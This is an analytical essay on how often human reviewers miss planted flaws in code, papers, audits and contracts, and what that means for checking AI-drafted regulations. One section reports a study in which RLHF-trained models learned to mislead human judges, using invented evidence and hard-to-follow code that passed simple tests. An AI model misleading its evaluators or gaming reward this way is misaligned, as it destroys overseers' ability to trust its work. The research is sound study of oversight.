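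The code contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. Eighty reviewers got a version open to SQL injection, in which the program pastes whatever a user types into a database command, so a user can type part of a command and change what the database does. Textbooks cover this attack, and there is a well-known cartoon about it. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative one. Both vulnerabilities arise because the program trusts its users' input, and both have the same basic remedy, but only SQL injection looks familiar.

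After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Flaw | Found in the ordinary review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Number without a limit (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

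Nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection found it after being warned that there was something to find. They evidently knew about this kind of flaw but had not been looking for it, and most of them said so. The warning helped far less with the unlimited number. Of the 52 people who had missed it, 45 missed it again.

Only six of the reasons reviewers gave for those 45 failures concerned a lack of knowledge or experience. Ten concerned inattention, and nine a focus on other aspects of the code. Eight more came from reviewers who mistook the vulnerability for an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted to check effort. Similarly, a reviewer told to expect a serious problem in an AI draft could find a wrong cross-reference and stop there.

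No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement after the warning could have come from reading the code twice. Rereading probably wasn't the main reason, since none of the 70 people who missed the ordinary bug on the first reading found it on the second. The warning was also stronger than most reviewers get.

A vaguer nudge may have no effect. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment that primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before they reviewed code. The priming made no significant difference, and the developers' attention to security remained intermittent.

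The missing limit on quantity is the better guide to self-defeating provisions, because the program accepts any quantity just as the pipeline rule accepts an investigation of any length. The design also avoids two problems with the requirements experiments, whose readers expected faults and met one every few lines. Here the reviewers had no warning at first, and the code contained only two planted faults. About one in five found the missing limit. That figure could be far off for a legislative attorney, because it comes from one flaw in one program and, as Braz and colleagues acknowledge, people may read more carefully when they are responsible for the code.

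The high detection rate for SQL injection offers some hope, because reviewers can learn to recognise a pattern. Drafters have no equally famous example of a definition that leaves a duty with no effect. If they had one, more of them might spot similar definitions. Trials of security checklists have since tested a version of this idea.

### Nobody can run a contract

Software teams can test a program before any customer relies on it, and testing caught errors in the Aetna program that two inspections had missed. A regulation usually gets its first real test when somebody has to obey it, so the same miss rate is more serious for a legal draft than for code.

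A reviewer can imitate a test by applying the text to an invented case. A leak that took four months to investigate would expose the fault in the pipeline rule at once. But a reviewer who chose one that took two days would get a report on the third day and might conclude that the rule works.

Programmers have the same problem in choosing test inputs. The testers in the Basili and Selby experiment ran 97 percent of the programs' statements, on average, but those who covered more of a program did not find more of its faults. This would be like applying every clause of a regulation to one well-behaved operator. To find the fault in the pipeline rule, a reviewer has to consider an operator who is slow, or who delays deliberately because the rule allows it.

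## Experiments with referees, auditors and lawyers

Scientists referee papers for journals, senior auditors review the files that junior ones compile, and lawyers read contracts before their clients sign. They all check other people's writing as part of their job, and they can't test it by running it, as a programmer can with code. A government lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted regulation therefore has more in common with them than with a programmer or a student. Most of the useful figures are about referees, because editors at a medical journal began sending them papers with deliberately inserted errors in the 1990s.

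### Eight errors in an accepted paper

Referees read a paper before publication, usually without pay, and advise the editor whether to print it. For a trial published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted but not yet printed, and added eight weaknesses. Martyn's chapter *Peer review* (2011), which retells the trial as a conversation between an editor and Socrates, describes these as errors of method, analysis and interpretation. The researchers sent the altered paper to 420 referees and got 221 reports back.

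The average report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, and 16 percent found none, according to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor at the time.

The trial mainly tested whether referees do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. The signature result matters for AI drafts because an agency might hope that a named lawyer who must sign off a draft will read it more carefully. That could still be true of a lawyer whose career depends on the outcome, since a referee who signs a poor report risks little more than embarrassment.

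One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the trial. Godlee and colleagues pooled its results with those of a group that knew but otherwise worked under the same conditions. The combined average was 1.9, so knowing about the trial probably made little difference. The referees do not seem to have expected planted errors, since Martyn recalls that a few felt tricked and wrote angry letters when they found out. In this respect they resembled ordinary reviewers more than the forewarned students in Haifa did.

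The referees may have noticed more than they reported. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer from the *BMJ*'s eight-error test recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A referee can sensibly stop there because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, but an agency lawyer who stopped after three bad clauses would leave the others in the rule.

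### What a day of training added

Godlee and Smith later took part in a larger trial at the same journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised the origins of three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part. They knew the papers were part of a study and had three weeks to review each one.

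*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the misses, reports that before any training the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29 percent. This is close to the rate in the earlier trial.

Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups start out alike. If the assignment is biased, one group may do better because its patients were healthier to begin with, and the trial no longer supports its conclusion. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not recommend rejection.

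Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject the papers had caught fewer errors than those who did. This also suggests that stopping early, after seeing enough to reject a paper, explains only some of the misses. If it were the main cause, the reviewers who rejected the papers would have caught fewer errors.

Reviewers were better at judging a paper as a whole than at finding its faults. All three papers deserved rejection, and about three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second, although on average they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. Overall judgment is less useful for catching a self-defeating provision, which may be the only serious fault in an otherwise competent rule.

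After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group got a self-taught package based on the same material, and a control group got nothing. The table shows the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found afterwards.

| Paper | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
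|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

The training package raised the detection rate on the second paper from 24 to 35 percent. On the third paper the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' earlier scores. The trained reviewers' averages rose slightly, but the control group's rose more, perhaps because the third paper's errors were easier to see or because the controls had learned from two rounds of practice. The later averages may also be slightly too high, since reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

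More than 80 percent of the people in each training group expected their reviews to improve. The reviews did improve, but only slightly, and even the best group missed almost two-thirds of the major errors. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, estimates the gain from training at about half an error per reviewer, with low certainty because the figure comes from a single trial.

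The *BMJ* course's results are discouraging for agencies that plan to train staff to check AI drafts, but their implications are narrow. The course taught general critical appraisal rather than drilling reviewers on one specific pattern, as a lesson on definitions that disable duties would.

### Statements that cannot both be true

Students who inspected the costume-shop requirements were better at finding contradictions than omissions, but medical readers did far worse with contradictions in a published trial report. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained at least 39 discrepancies, which the researchers define as statements or results that cannot both be true. All were original to the report and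 had passed the journal's peer review.

The readers missed 95.3 percent of the discrepancies, and 62 percent of the readers found none. Eighty-two percent missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy. The scoring was generous, since a reader who pointed out a few examples of one type in a table got credit for every example of that type in that table.

Several of the discrepancies are obvious once pointed out. In one table, a control group's average falls from 1,546 to 1,539, but the report gives the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Elsewhere, 18.1 percent of 200 patients have a certain lesion, which would be 36.2 people. Patients who had died or dropped out of contact are recorded as returning for check-ups.

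The costume-shop contradictions were easier to catch partly because they were in plain sentences a few lines apart. To find an impossible percentage, a reader has to stop and do an unprompted calculation. The flaw in the pipeline definition can be found without arithmetic, and its difficulty is somewhere between the two.

How closely the readers followed their instructions may matter more than the headline rate. Cole and colleagues had told everyone to look for discrepancies, but when asked afterwards what they had been doing, only 30 percent described searching for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had looked for the trial's conclusions or compared its two groups of patients, which is how doctors normally read such a report. A lawyer told to look for provisions that defeat a rule might similarly go back to reading for what the rule requires.

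The 95 percent miss rate probably overstates how much a professional reviewer would miss. Half of the readers were medical students, the median reading time was 20 minutes, and nothing depended on the result. But more time helped only slightly, and even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found just 11.5 percent of the discrepancies.

The researchers also made mistakes. They had studied the report closely before the experiment and knew of 37 discrepancies, but their readers found two more. They had also counted some missing markers of statistical significance as discrepancies, until the referees of their own paper pointed out that most of these did not meet the paper's definition. The referees had compared a definition with the items it was supposed to cover, and the same type of check would expose the pipeline rule. This one case doesn't show how often referees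 catch such mismatches, but it shows that an attentive outsider can catch one that ten authors missed.

In all three experiments the average reader reported only two or three faults, although the documents contained eight, nine and 39. Detection rates from these documents may therefore be a poor guide to how often readers would catch a single fault. Someone who reports two of eight faults and then stops has a detection rate of 25 percent, but might well have found the fault in a document with only one. A document with many faults may also make readers more alert, which would raise the detection rate, and the experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

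### Layers of review in an audit

Government drafts usually pass through several levels of review, and so do audit files. Staff auditors test a company's accounts and record the work in working papers, which a senior auditor and then a manager review. Researchers have used such files to study two types of error. Mechanical errors are slips in doing or recording the work, such as a total that doesn't match the ledger. Conceptual errors are failures of judgement, such as relying on a test that could not have revealed the problem. In a draft regulation, a wrong cross-reference would be a mechanical error, and the definition of "confirmed" would be a conceptual one.

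Auditors of different ranks tend to catch different errors. Seniors identify conceptual errors more accurately than staff auditors, who are more accurate on mechanical errors. A staff auditor and a senior do better when their findings are combined than two auditors of the same rank. Ramsay had already found differences between seniors and managers in 1994, and the overall pattern is that reviewers pay more attention to concepts as they rise in rank.

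Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, studied auditors who specialise in one industry. They had seniors and managers work individually, then combined their results on paper to form "nominal teams". Including seniors in these teams helped because they detected more of the mechanical errors than managers did.

This result is more hopeful than that of the railway experiment, in which nine teams of similar students kept missing the same faults. Reviewers with different experience miss different faults, so a second reader of another rank may help more than one of the same rank. But using nominal teams means assuming that people read as carefully in a team as they would alone. A manager who knows that a senior has already read the file may read it less carefully, and so may a senior who knows that a manager will read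 it next.

The number of review layers can also overstate how thoroughly a document has been checked for self-defeating provisions. Suppose a paralegal, a junior lawyer and a senior counsel all check the pipeline rule, but the first two mostly correct numbering, citations and grammar. Only the senior counsel is then likely to notice that the deadline never starts.

The auditing literature recommends making the division of labour official, with seniors concentrating on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones, though firms commonly have both ranks look for everything. Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested this advice with 35 managers and 39 seniors in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*. Reporting on the efficiency of specialised review in 2000, they said that it took longer and led to more errors than having each reviewer look for everything. They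 recommended that seniors and managers both carry out full reviews.

This may be because the two kinds of checking depend on each other. Looking up where the pipeline rule defines "confirmed" is a clerical task, but it is also how a reader would discover the conceptual fault. If a junior reviewer checks that the cross-reference works and a senior reviewer considers only the policy, each may do their part correctly without comparing the definition with the deadline.

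Senior auditors do not seem to judge the reliability of their own reviews any better than junior ones. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors, and that staff and senior auditors did not differ in this for either mechanical or conceptual errors. The professional programmers in the Basili and Selby experiment were also overconfident. An agency should therefore be wary of treating a senior lawyer's confidence in a draft as evidence that the draft is sound.

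### Twenty lawyers and five confidentiality agreements

LawGeex, which sells contract-review software, measured how well lawyers read contracts. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), gives experienced lawyers an average score of 85 percent and the company's software 94 percent. LawGeex stood to gain from a low human score, although law professors were involved in the study.

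The 20 lawyers read five non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. The Law Gazette reported that the agreements were publicly available and used by US companies. The lawyers had up to four hours to identify 30 legal issues, such as arbitration and indemnification, according to Terms.Law's *Artificial Intelligence Evaluates Contracts Better Than Lawyers* (2018). They took 92 minutes on average, or about 18 minutes per agreement.

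The legal-technology blog Prism Legal identifies the 85 percent as an F-measure, which accounts for false alarms as well as detection, as the Madrid students' scores did. A lawyer who raised no false alarms would score 85 percent by finding 74 percent of the issues, and one who raised any would have to find more to reach the same score. The average detection rate was therefore at least 74 percent, about three times the rate for the *BMJ*'s referees.

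The lowest-scoring lawyer got 67 percent overall, according to the technology site TOP500, and the best matched the software. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that one lawyer identified only 55 percent of the relevant issues in one of the agreements. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who helped choose the list of issues, pointed out that the lawyers had worked in conditions far removed from the usual pressures of practice. A busy lawyer might well do worse.

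The task also differed from finding a self-defeating provision. The academics had chosen issues that they expected to appear in a standard non-disclosure agreement, so an experienced lawyer would know most of them before opening the document. A lawyer can spot an indemnification clause by recognising a familiar topic, without working out whether the clause undermines another one.

An invented agreement might protect a company's designs but exempt any information that "is or becomes public". This exception is common, and a lawyer working from a checklist could tick it off under "exceptions to confidentiality". Careful drafters add that the recipient must not have caused the publication. Without those words, a recipient could breach the agreement by posting the designs online, then argue that it no longer covers them. A scorer who counted only topics would give full marks to a lawyer who found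 the exception but missed this flaw.

### Why lawyers scored so much higher than referees

The lawyers got better results than the referees in less time, so time does not explain the gap. They spent about 18 minutes on each agreement, whereas Martyn estimates that refereeing a paper takes at least a couple of hours. However, a scientific paper is harder to read than a standard contract.

Motivation may account for some of it. Referees get no pay and little credit, few have had training, and they know that others will catch some of what they miss. Martyn notes that the *BMJ* had about 100,000 subscribers, who wrote in to point out errors after publication. A scientist can gain a reputation by exposing a flaw in a published paper, but someone who finds a loophole in a regulation may gain more by using it, so an agency cannot count on its readers to report errors. However, its lawyers have stronger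 reasons than an unpaid referee to read a draft carefully.

The type of fault probably matters most. Lawyers did well when looking for familiar topics in a familiar form of contract. Referees, too, were best at finding biased randomisation, a well-known flaw in a type of study that many of them had read before. They were particularly poor at noticing errors about a study's context, according to Schroter and colleagues. The programmers likewise caught the SQL injection far more often than the missing limit.

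Refereeing is the closer match to searching for self-defeating provisions. A referee checks whether a paper's methods could support its conclusion, much as someone reviewing the pipeline rule checks whether a definition still allows early warning. The *BMJ*'s referees, each reading alone, found roughly a quarter to a third of such faults in papers. They had a stated conclusion to test, but some reviewers of AI drafts cannot rely on having a stated purpose.

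## Experiments on how AI drafting changes the reviewer's attention

People wrote the requirements, code, spreadsheets and papers used in the experiments described so far, so the detection rates may not hold when a model writes the text. Models may make different mistakes from human drafters, and their prose may change how readers respond to the same mistake. A handful of experiments since 2024 are relevant, most of them using business documents or code.

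### A polished proposal with two flaws

The closest experiment is a 2026 study by Atlassian, which sells software for office teams. Its researchers asked 903 knowledge workers to review a colleague's draft proposal to reduce support requests to an IT department by building a self-help site. The draft had no plan for directing employees to the site, and it measured success by the site's traffic instead of by the number of support requests.

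The researchers planted both flaws, and both resemble self-defeating provisions. A site that employees never hear about is like a duty with no trigger. Traffic is a measure that does not track the goal, since a confusing site might get more visits from people who keep coming back for an answer. The requirements experiments had no planted flaw of that kind.

Atlassian randomly gave each reader one of three versions. The first was unpolished. In the second, AI had fixed the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The third had the same polish, plus the line "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

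| Measure | Unpolished | AI-polished | AI-polished, marked as an early draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging the first flaw (no adoption plan) | baseline | 22% less likely | close to baseline |
| Flagging the second flaw (wrong success measure) | baseline | 15% less likely | close to baseline |
| Willingness to give feedback | baseline | 18% lower | baseline |
| Readers who thought the draft highly finalised | about 15% | 37% | 21% |
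| Readers who thought the author had put in high effort | about 38% | 64% | 69% |

The two "about" figures follow from the ratios that Atlassian reports.

The falls of 22 and 15 percent are relative, and Atlassian gives no absolute detection rates. If 60 percent of the people who read the unpolished draft flagged the missing plan, a 22 percent fall would lower that share to about 47 percent and raise the miss rate from 40 to about 53 percent. If only 20 percent flagged it, the same fall would raise the miss rate only from 80 to about 84 percent.

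Atlassian calls the drop in detection significant, which hints at the missing rates. With about 300 readers in each group, a 22 percent fall would be statistically significant only if at least a third of the first group had found the flaw, and a 15 percent fall only if more than half had. Either the flaws were fairly easy to find, or the company is using "significant" loosely.

Another reason for caution is that Atlassian ran the study itself and makes products for writing and sharing drafts like the one in the study. It also used a language model to code all the written answers, including which comments counted as finding a flaw, and mentions no human check of the coding. A vague comment such as "how will we know it worked?" could have been coded as finding a flaw or as missing it.

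Polish sharply reduced detection among people under 30 and entry-level employees, but made no meaningful difference among managers or people aged 46 and over. A legislative attorney with 12 years' experience is probably more like the managers. However, splitting 903 people by age and rank leaves small groups, in which a moderate drop would be hard to see. Managers also read many project proposals and may have relied on that familiarity, which would not help them with a pipeline regulation.

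If the result carries over to legal drafts, the earlier rates need only a modest correction. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of the faults in a rough draft would catch roughly 23 to 26 percent of the same faults after a model polished it.

### Answers trained to win approval

The Atlassian researchers chose the flaws themselves, so their experiment can't show whether a model's own mistakes are harder to see. An earlier study addressed that question. Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the original model to get high scores from the reward model. If raters overlook subtle errors, this training may reward answers that only look right.

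Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

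Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but human judges approved their answers more often. The table shows how often the judges approved wrong answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges took as much care as before. Those judging answers used their full three minutes both times. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

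Training changed the models' mistakes. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote denser code that was hard to follow, so the judges relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. It also made fewer of the common errors that the judges looked for first. Similarly, a lawyer who judges a draft regulation by its cross-references and numbering could approve one in which those are correct but a deadline never starts.

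Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the explanation in their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original study's training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model did not see the passages at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they restored the passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

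The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. The newer model also stopped gaming the reward when they cut the passages again, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often cannot read everything either. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

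Despite the critique, the human results still measure how persuasive errors affect reviewers. People approved many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another, though they put in at least as much effort. It is much less clear that current models, which are far more capable and trained differently, make errors of that kind. The risk is presumably greatest where developers cannot reliably check a model's work and must rely on whether people like it, which may well be true of statutory drafting.

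Raters' approval may also be less stable than it appears. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they missed 91 percent of the swaps. People who don't notice that their own verdict has changed are unlikely to catch subtle faults reliably.

### When readers only think that AI wrote it

Two experiments with programmers tested the effect of the label alone by showing people the same code with different claims about its origin. They are relevant to whether an agency's lawyers would read a draft more sceptically if they knew a model wrote it.

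Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files of human-written code. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60 percent longer, but the distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

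Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt in their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Reviewers of AI drafts could do the same. If the prompt for the pipeline rule said that the regulator must learn of leaks early, a reviewer could check whether the definition of "confirmed" serves that purpose. Checking a draft against its prompt would not reveal anything the prompt's writer had forgotten.

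*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Microsoft in which 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. A note saying that the author had used AI changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they left. Nearly all the engineers (97.8 percent) used AI to write code themselves. The note was part of a short message about the code, and some engineers may have overlooked it. Butler and colleagues do not report how many bugs the engineers found, but some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers had to require at least one comment.

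Labels can still affect how people judge the author. In a separate 2026 Atlassian experiment with 961 US knowledge workers, people who disclosed that they had used AI risked seeming lazy. Butler and colleagues think familiarity explains why their result differs from earlier ones. They cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which the penalty for using AI came from reviewers who had not adopted it.

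Neither code experiment suggests that people review less carefully because they believe AI wrote something. The drop in Atlassian's polish experiment therefore more likely came from the polished text than from beliefs about who wrote it. A "drafted with AI" notice may be useful for other reasons, but these results give little reason to expect that it would help reviewers find more faults.

### Law students who had learned to check

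Law schools now routinely warn students about AI errors, but the warnings do not always work. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained students to verify AI output and then let them use AI in an assignment about self-driving vehicles. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to take part in the study, *Borderline disaster*. A notable portion submitted fabricated or inaccurate material from AI tools.

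Alimardani writes in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, that wholly invented sources were rare. More often, the source was real but did not support the sentence that cited it. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, this figure applied to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. The student's claim was still plausible without these conditions, just as an exception to a confidentiality agreement is still plausible without the words that limit it.

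Alimardani also missed several of these errors when first marking the work, and found them only after spending several hours checking each assignment. Alimardani would probably not have done this checking without the study. This is one teacher's recollection, with no count of errors caught and missed and no comparison group that worked without AI. It does suggest that an expert reading at normal speed can miss errors that the same expert finds by comparing each claim with its source.

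Alimardani calls the problem "verification drift", in which users begin cautiously, read a run of accurate and well-written text, and gradually stop checking. This could plausibly happen to someone reviewing a long regulation whose first forty pages are sound. However, the study did not measure students' trust as they worked, so the drift is a proposed explanation. Students who were short of time could have made the same errors.

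Encountering invented citations may make people check more carefully. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly met invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. The cause could run the other way, since students who check more citations will discover more false ones.

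Warnings also seem to work only on the kind of error they name, and sometimes they don't work even on that. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex mathematics, according to Scientific American. Students who got the warning about sources checked the summaries significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and some students said they had trusted AI's mathematical ability from the start. Lawyers who have heard mostly about invented cases may likewise look up every case in a draft without checking the definitions.

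Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial with about 100 law students, in which those who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50 to 70 percent better than the others. They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their own memos. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse because students who knew the problem and had already analysed it well accepted changes that damaged their analysis.

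The effect of AI help also depends on its form. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students analysed legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages in the complaint, the students finished about 30 percent faster with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. Highlighting may have done no harm because the students were still reading the original document.

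### Why polish might hide a flaw

Researchers and commentators usually explain why people miss more in AI text by its fluency, since people accept text more readily when it is easy to read. Atlassian's results don't fit this well, because its readers spent 62 percent more time on the polished proposal and read it 31 percent more slowly, so the polish had made it harder to read. A narrower version of the explanation fits better. Typing errors and abbreviations may signal that a draft needs careful review, as Atlassian's researchers suspected, and a model removes them without fixing the underlying problems.

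How finished a draft looks is a better explanation for readers' leniency than how hard they think its author worked. Readers of the "Early Draft" version gave the author even more credit for effort, yet they flagged the flaws almost as often as readers of the unpolished version. Their belief that the draft was nearly finished fell from 37 to 21 percent. The explanation is still uncertain because the label came with a request for feedback. A fourth group, given the label but no request, would have helped to separate the two effects.

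The request matters because Atlassian could count a flaw only if a reader wrote about it. Some readers of the polished draft may have noticed the missing plan but decided it was too late, or too rude, to mention it. In that case, the drafter could fix the problem by asking for criticism. If readers did not notice the flaw, asking would help only by changing how they read. The published results cannot separate these two explanations, although the recovery after a one-line label suggests that some of the effect came from readers who noticed the flaw but did not mention it.

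Deference to the AI may also explain why reviewers miss self-defeating provisions. When Valerio Capraro and Chiara Marcoccia gave people AI advice, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent while confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 percent, and paying people for good answers barely helped. These people were answering questions rather than reviewing a document, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot whether a definition is sound would be in much the same position.

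People also defer to senior colleagues. The Microsoft engineers rated identical code as better written, more readable and more secure when the label named a principal engineer as the author rather than a junior one. The label did not change the number of comments they made, so it affected their opinion of the code more clearly than their search for problems. Reviewers could still trust an AI draft somewhat more than its content justifies because a general counsel circulated it.

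None of these experiments varied the volume of text, though it may matter most in practice. A model can produce a draft rule in minutes, while Alimardani needed several hours to check one student assignment. Atlassian's reading times suggest that the polished proposal was somewhat longer than the unpolished one. That could account for part of the extra reading time and perhaps some of the missed flaws. To measure the effect, researchers would have to put the same faulty clause into a short draft and a long one.

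### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have planted self-defeating clauses in an AI-drafted law, contract or policy and measured how many of them human reviewers found. Atlassian's experiment comes closest, but it used a short business proposal, and the company withheld the detection rates.

Court records cannot replace experiments. The Law Gazette reported that by June 2026 a database kept by the data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court decisions in cases involving AI hallucinations, most of them fabricated case law. A practitioner told the Gazette that the harder question is how to spot "a real, plausible clause that is simply wrong". Such clauses seldom get into the database because looking up a citation doesn't expose them.

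Several projects have made materials that would suit experiments on human reviewers but used them for other purposes. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether language models can detect discrepancies in contracts. For *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a language model for Japanese law, researchers planted 26 kinds of one-sided problem, such as unlimited liability for one party, in 322 sound contract clauses. They used the clauses to train the model and did not measure how many of the problems a lawyer would catch. Not all of these clauses would be self-defeating, because a one-sided clause may do what its drafter wanted.

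Teachers have come closer to testing people. An exercise from the University of Wisconsin Law School gives students an AI-generated memo with deliberate errors and asks them to rate their confidence in it before and after checking it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a platform that inserts small bugs into AI-written code and records how students respond. The Wisconsin exercise could produce detection rates if teachers collected the students' marked-up copies, but its errors are mostly in citations and statements of law.

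A proper test would put the same self-defeating clause into a human draft and an AI draft of the same rule, of equal length, and give each to working lawyers without telling them anything was wrong. Afterwards the researchers would show the lawyers the clause and ask whether they had noticed it. This would separate lawyers who missed the fault from those who saw it and kept quiet, although some would no doubt falsely claim to have noticed it.

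## Harmful clauses found in documents already in force

The people who reviewed contracts, laws and software already in use had money or reputations at stake, and most of the faults in these documents arose naturally rather than being planted for an experiment. But the documents contain only the faults that survived review, and there is seldom a way to tell from them how many the reviewers caught. A hundred bad clauses found in signed contracts could be what remained of 110 in the drafts, or of a thousand. People also wrote nearly all of this text, so it provides a baseline for AI drafts rather than a test of them.

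### Three thousand filed contracts

Public companies in the United States file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them online. Spellbook, which sells AI contract-review software, analysed 3,019 of these contracts, filed by more than 500 companies between 2005 and 2026. According to Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*, six in ten had drafting issues and "one in 40 was high-risk".

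That last figure is a share of issues, although it follows a count of contracts and readers could easily take it to mean one contract in 40. Spellbook counted 3,661 issues and graded 94 of them high-risk, or 2.6 percent. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) gives the figure as 2.5 percent and also applies it to errors. There were 3.1 high-risk issues per 100 contracts, so at most 3.1 percent of contracts had any, and fewer if some had several.

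Spellbook defines an issue as something a careful lawyer would want to review before signing, so the 60 percent includes typos and broken cross-references. A high-risk issue is a mistake that changes the agreement's meaning in a way that substantially harms at least one party. Not all high-risk issues are self-defeating provisions, since a wrong figure can cost one side money in a contract that otherwise works.

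Some of the examples do fit the definition. Under the terms of a technology company's bonds, interest begins to accrue on the date the bonds mature, thirty years after they are issued. Read literally, the bonds never earn interest, just as the deadline in the pipeline rule never starts. One loan agreement raises the interest rate after a default but omits the new rate. A purchase agreement requires the parties to take every dispute to the Texas courts and also to resolve every dispute by arbitration.

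Spellbook's own software flagged the issues. The company says it counted only mistakes it could verify from the document itself, and that it ran the software in a conservative mode. But it describes no check by independent lawyers and gives no false-alarm rate. It calls its numbers a floor, which is true only if nearly all the flags were correct. If a third of the 94 were false alarms, the rate would fall to about two per 100 contracts. Spellbook also has a commercial interest in a high figure. On the other hand, it excluded anything that depended on a document outside the filing, so it would have missed a clause giving precedence to a separate safety manual.

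The survey can't measure how well the lawyers reviewed these contracts, because the 94 high-risk issues that survived are consistent with very different catch rates. If the lawyers caught three-quarters of the high-risk issues, roughly the share of familiar issues that lawyers found in LawGeex's test, the drafts would have contained about 376. If they caught only a quarter, as the *BMJ*'s referees did, the drafts would have contained about 125.

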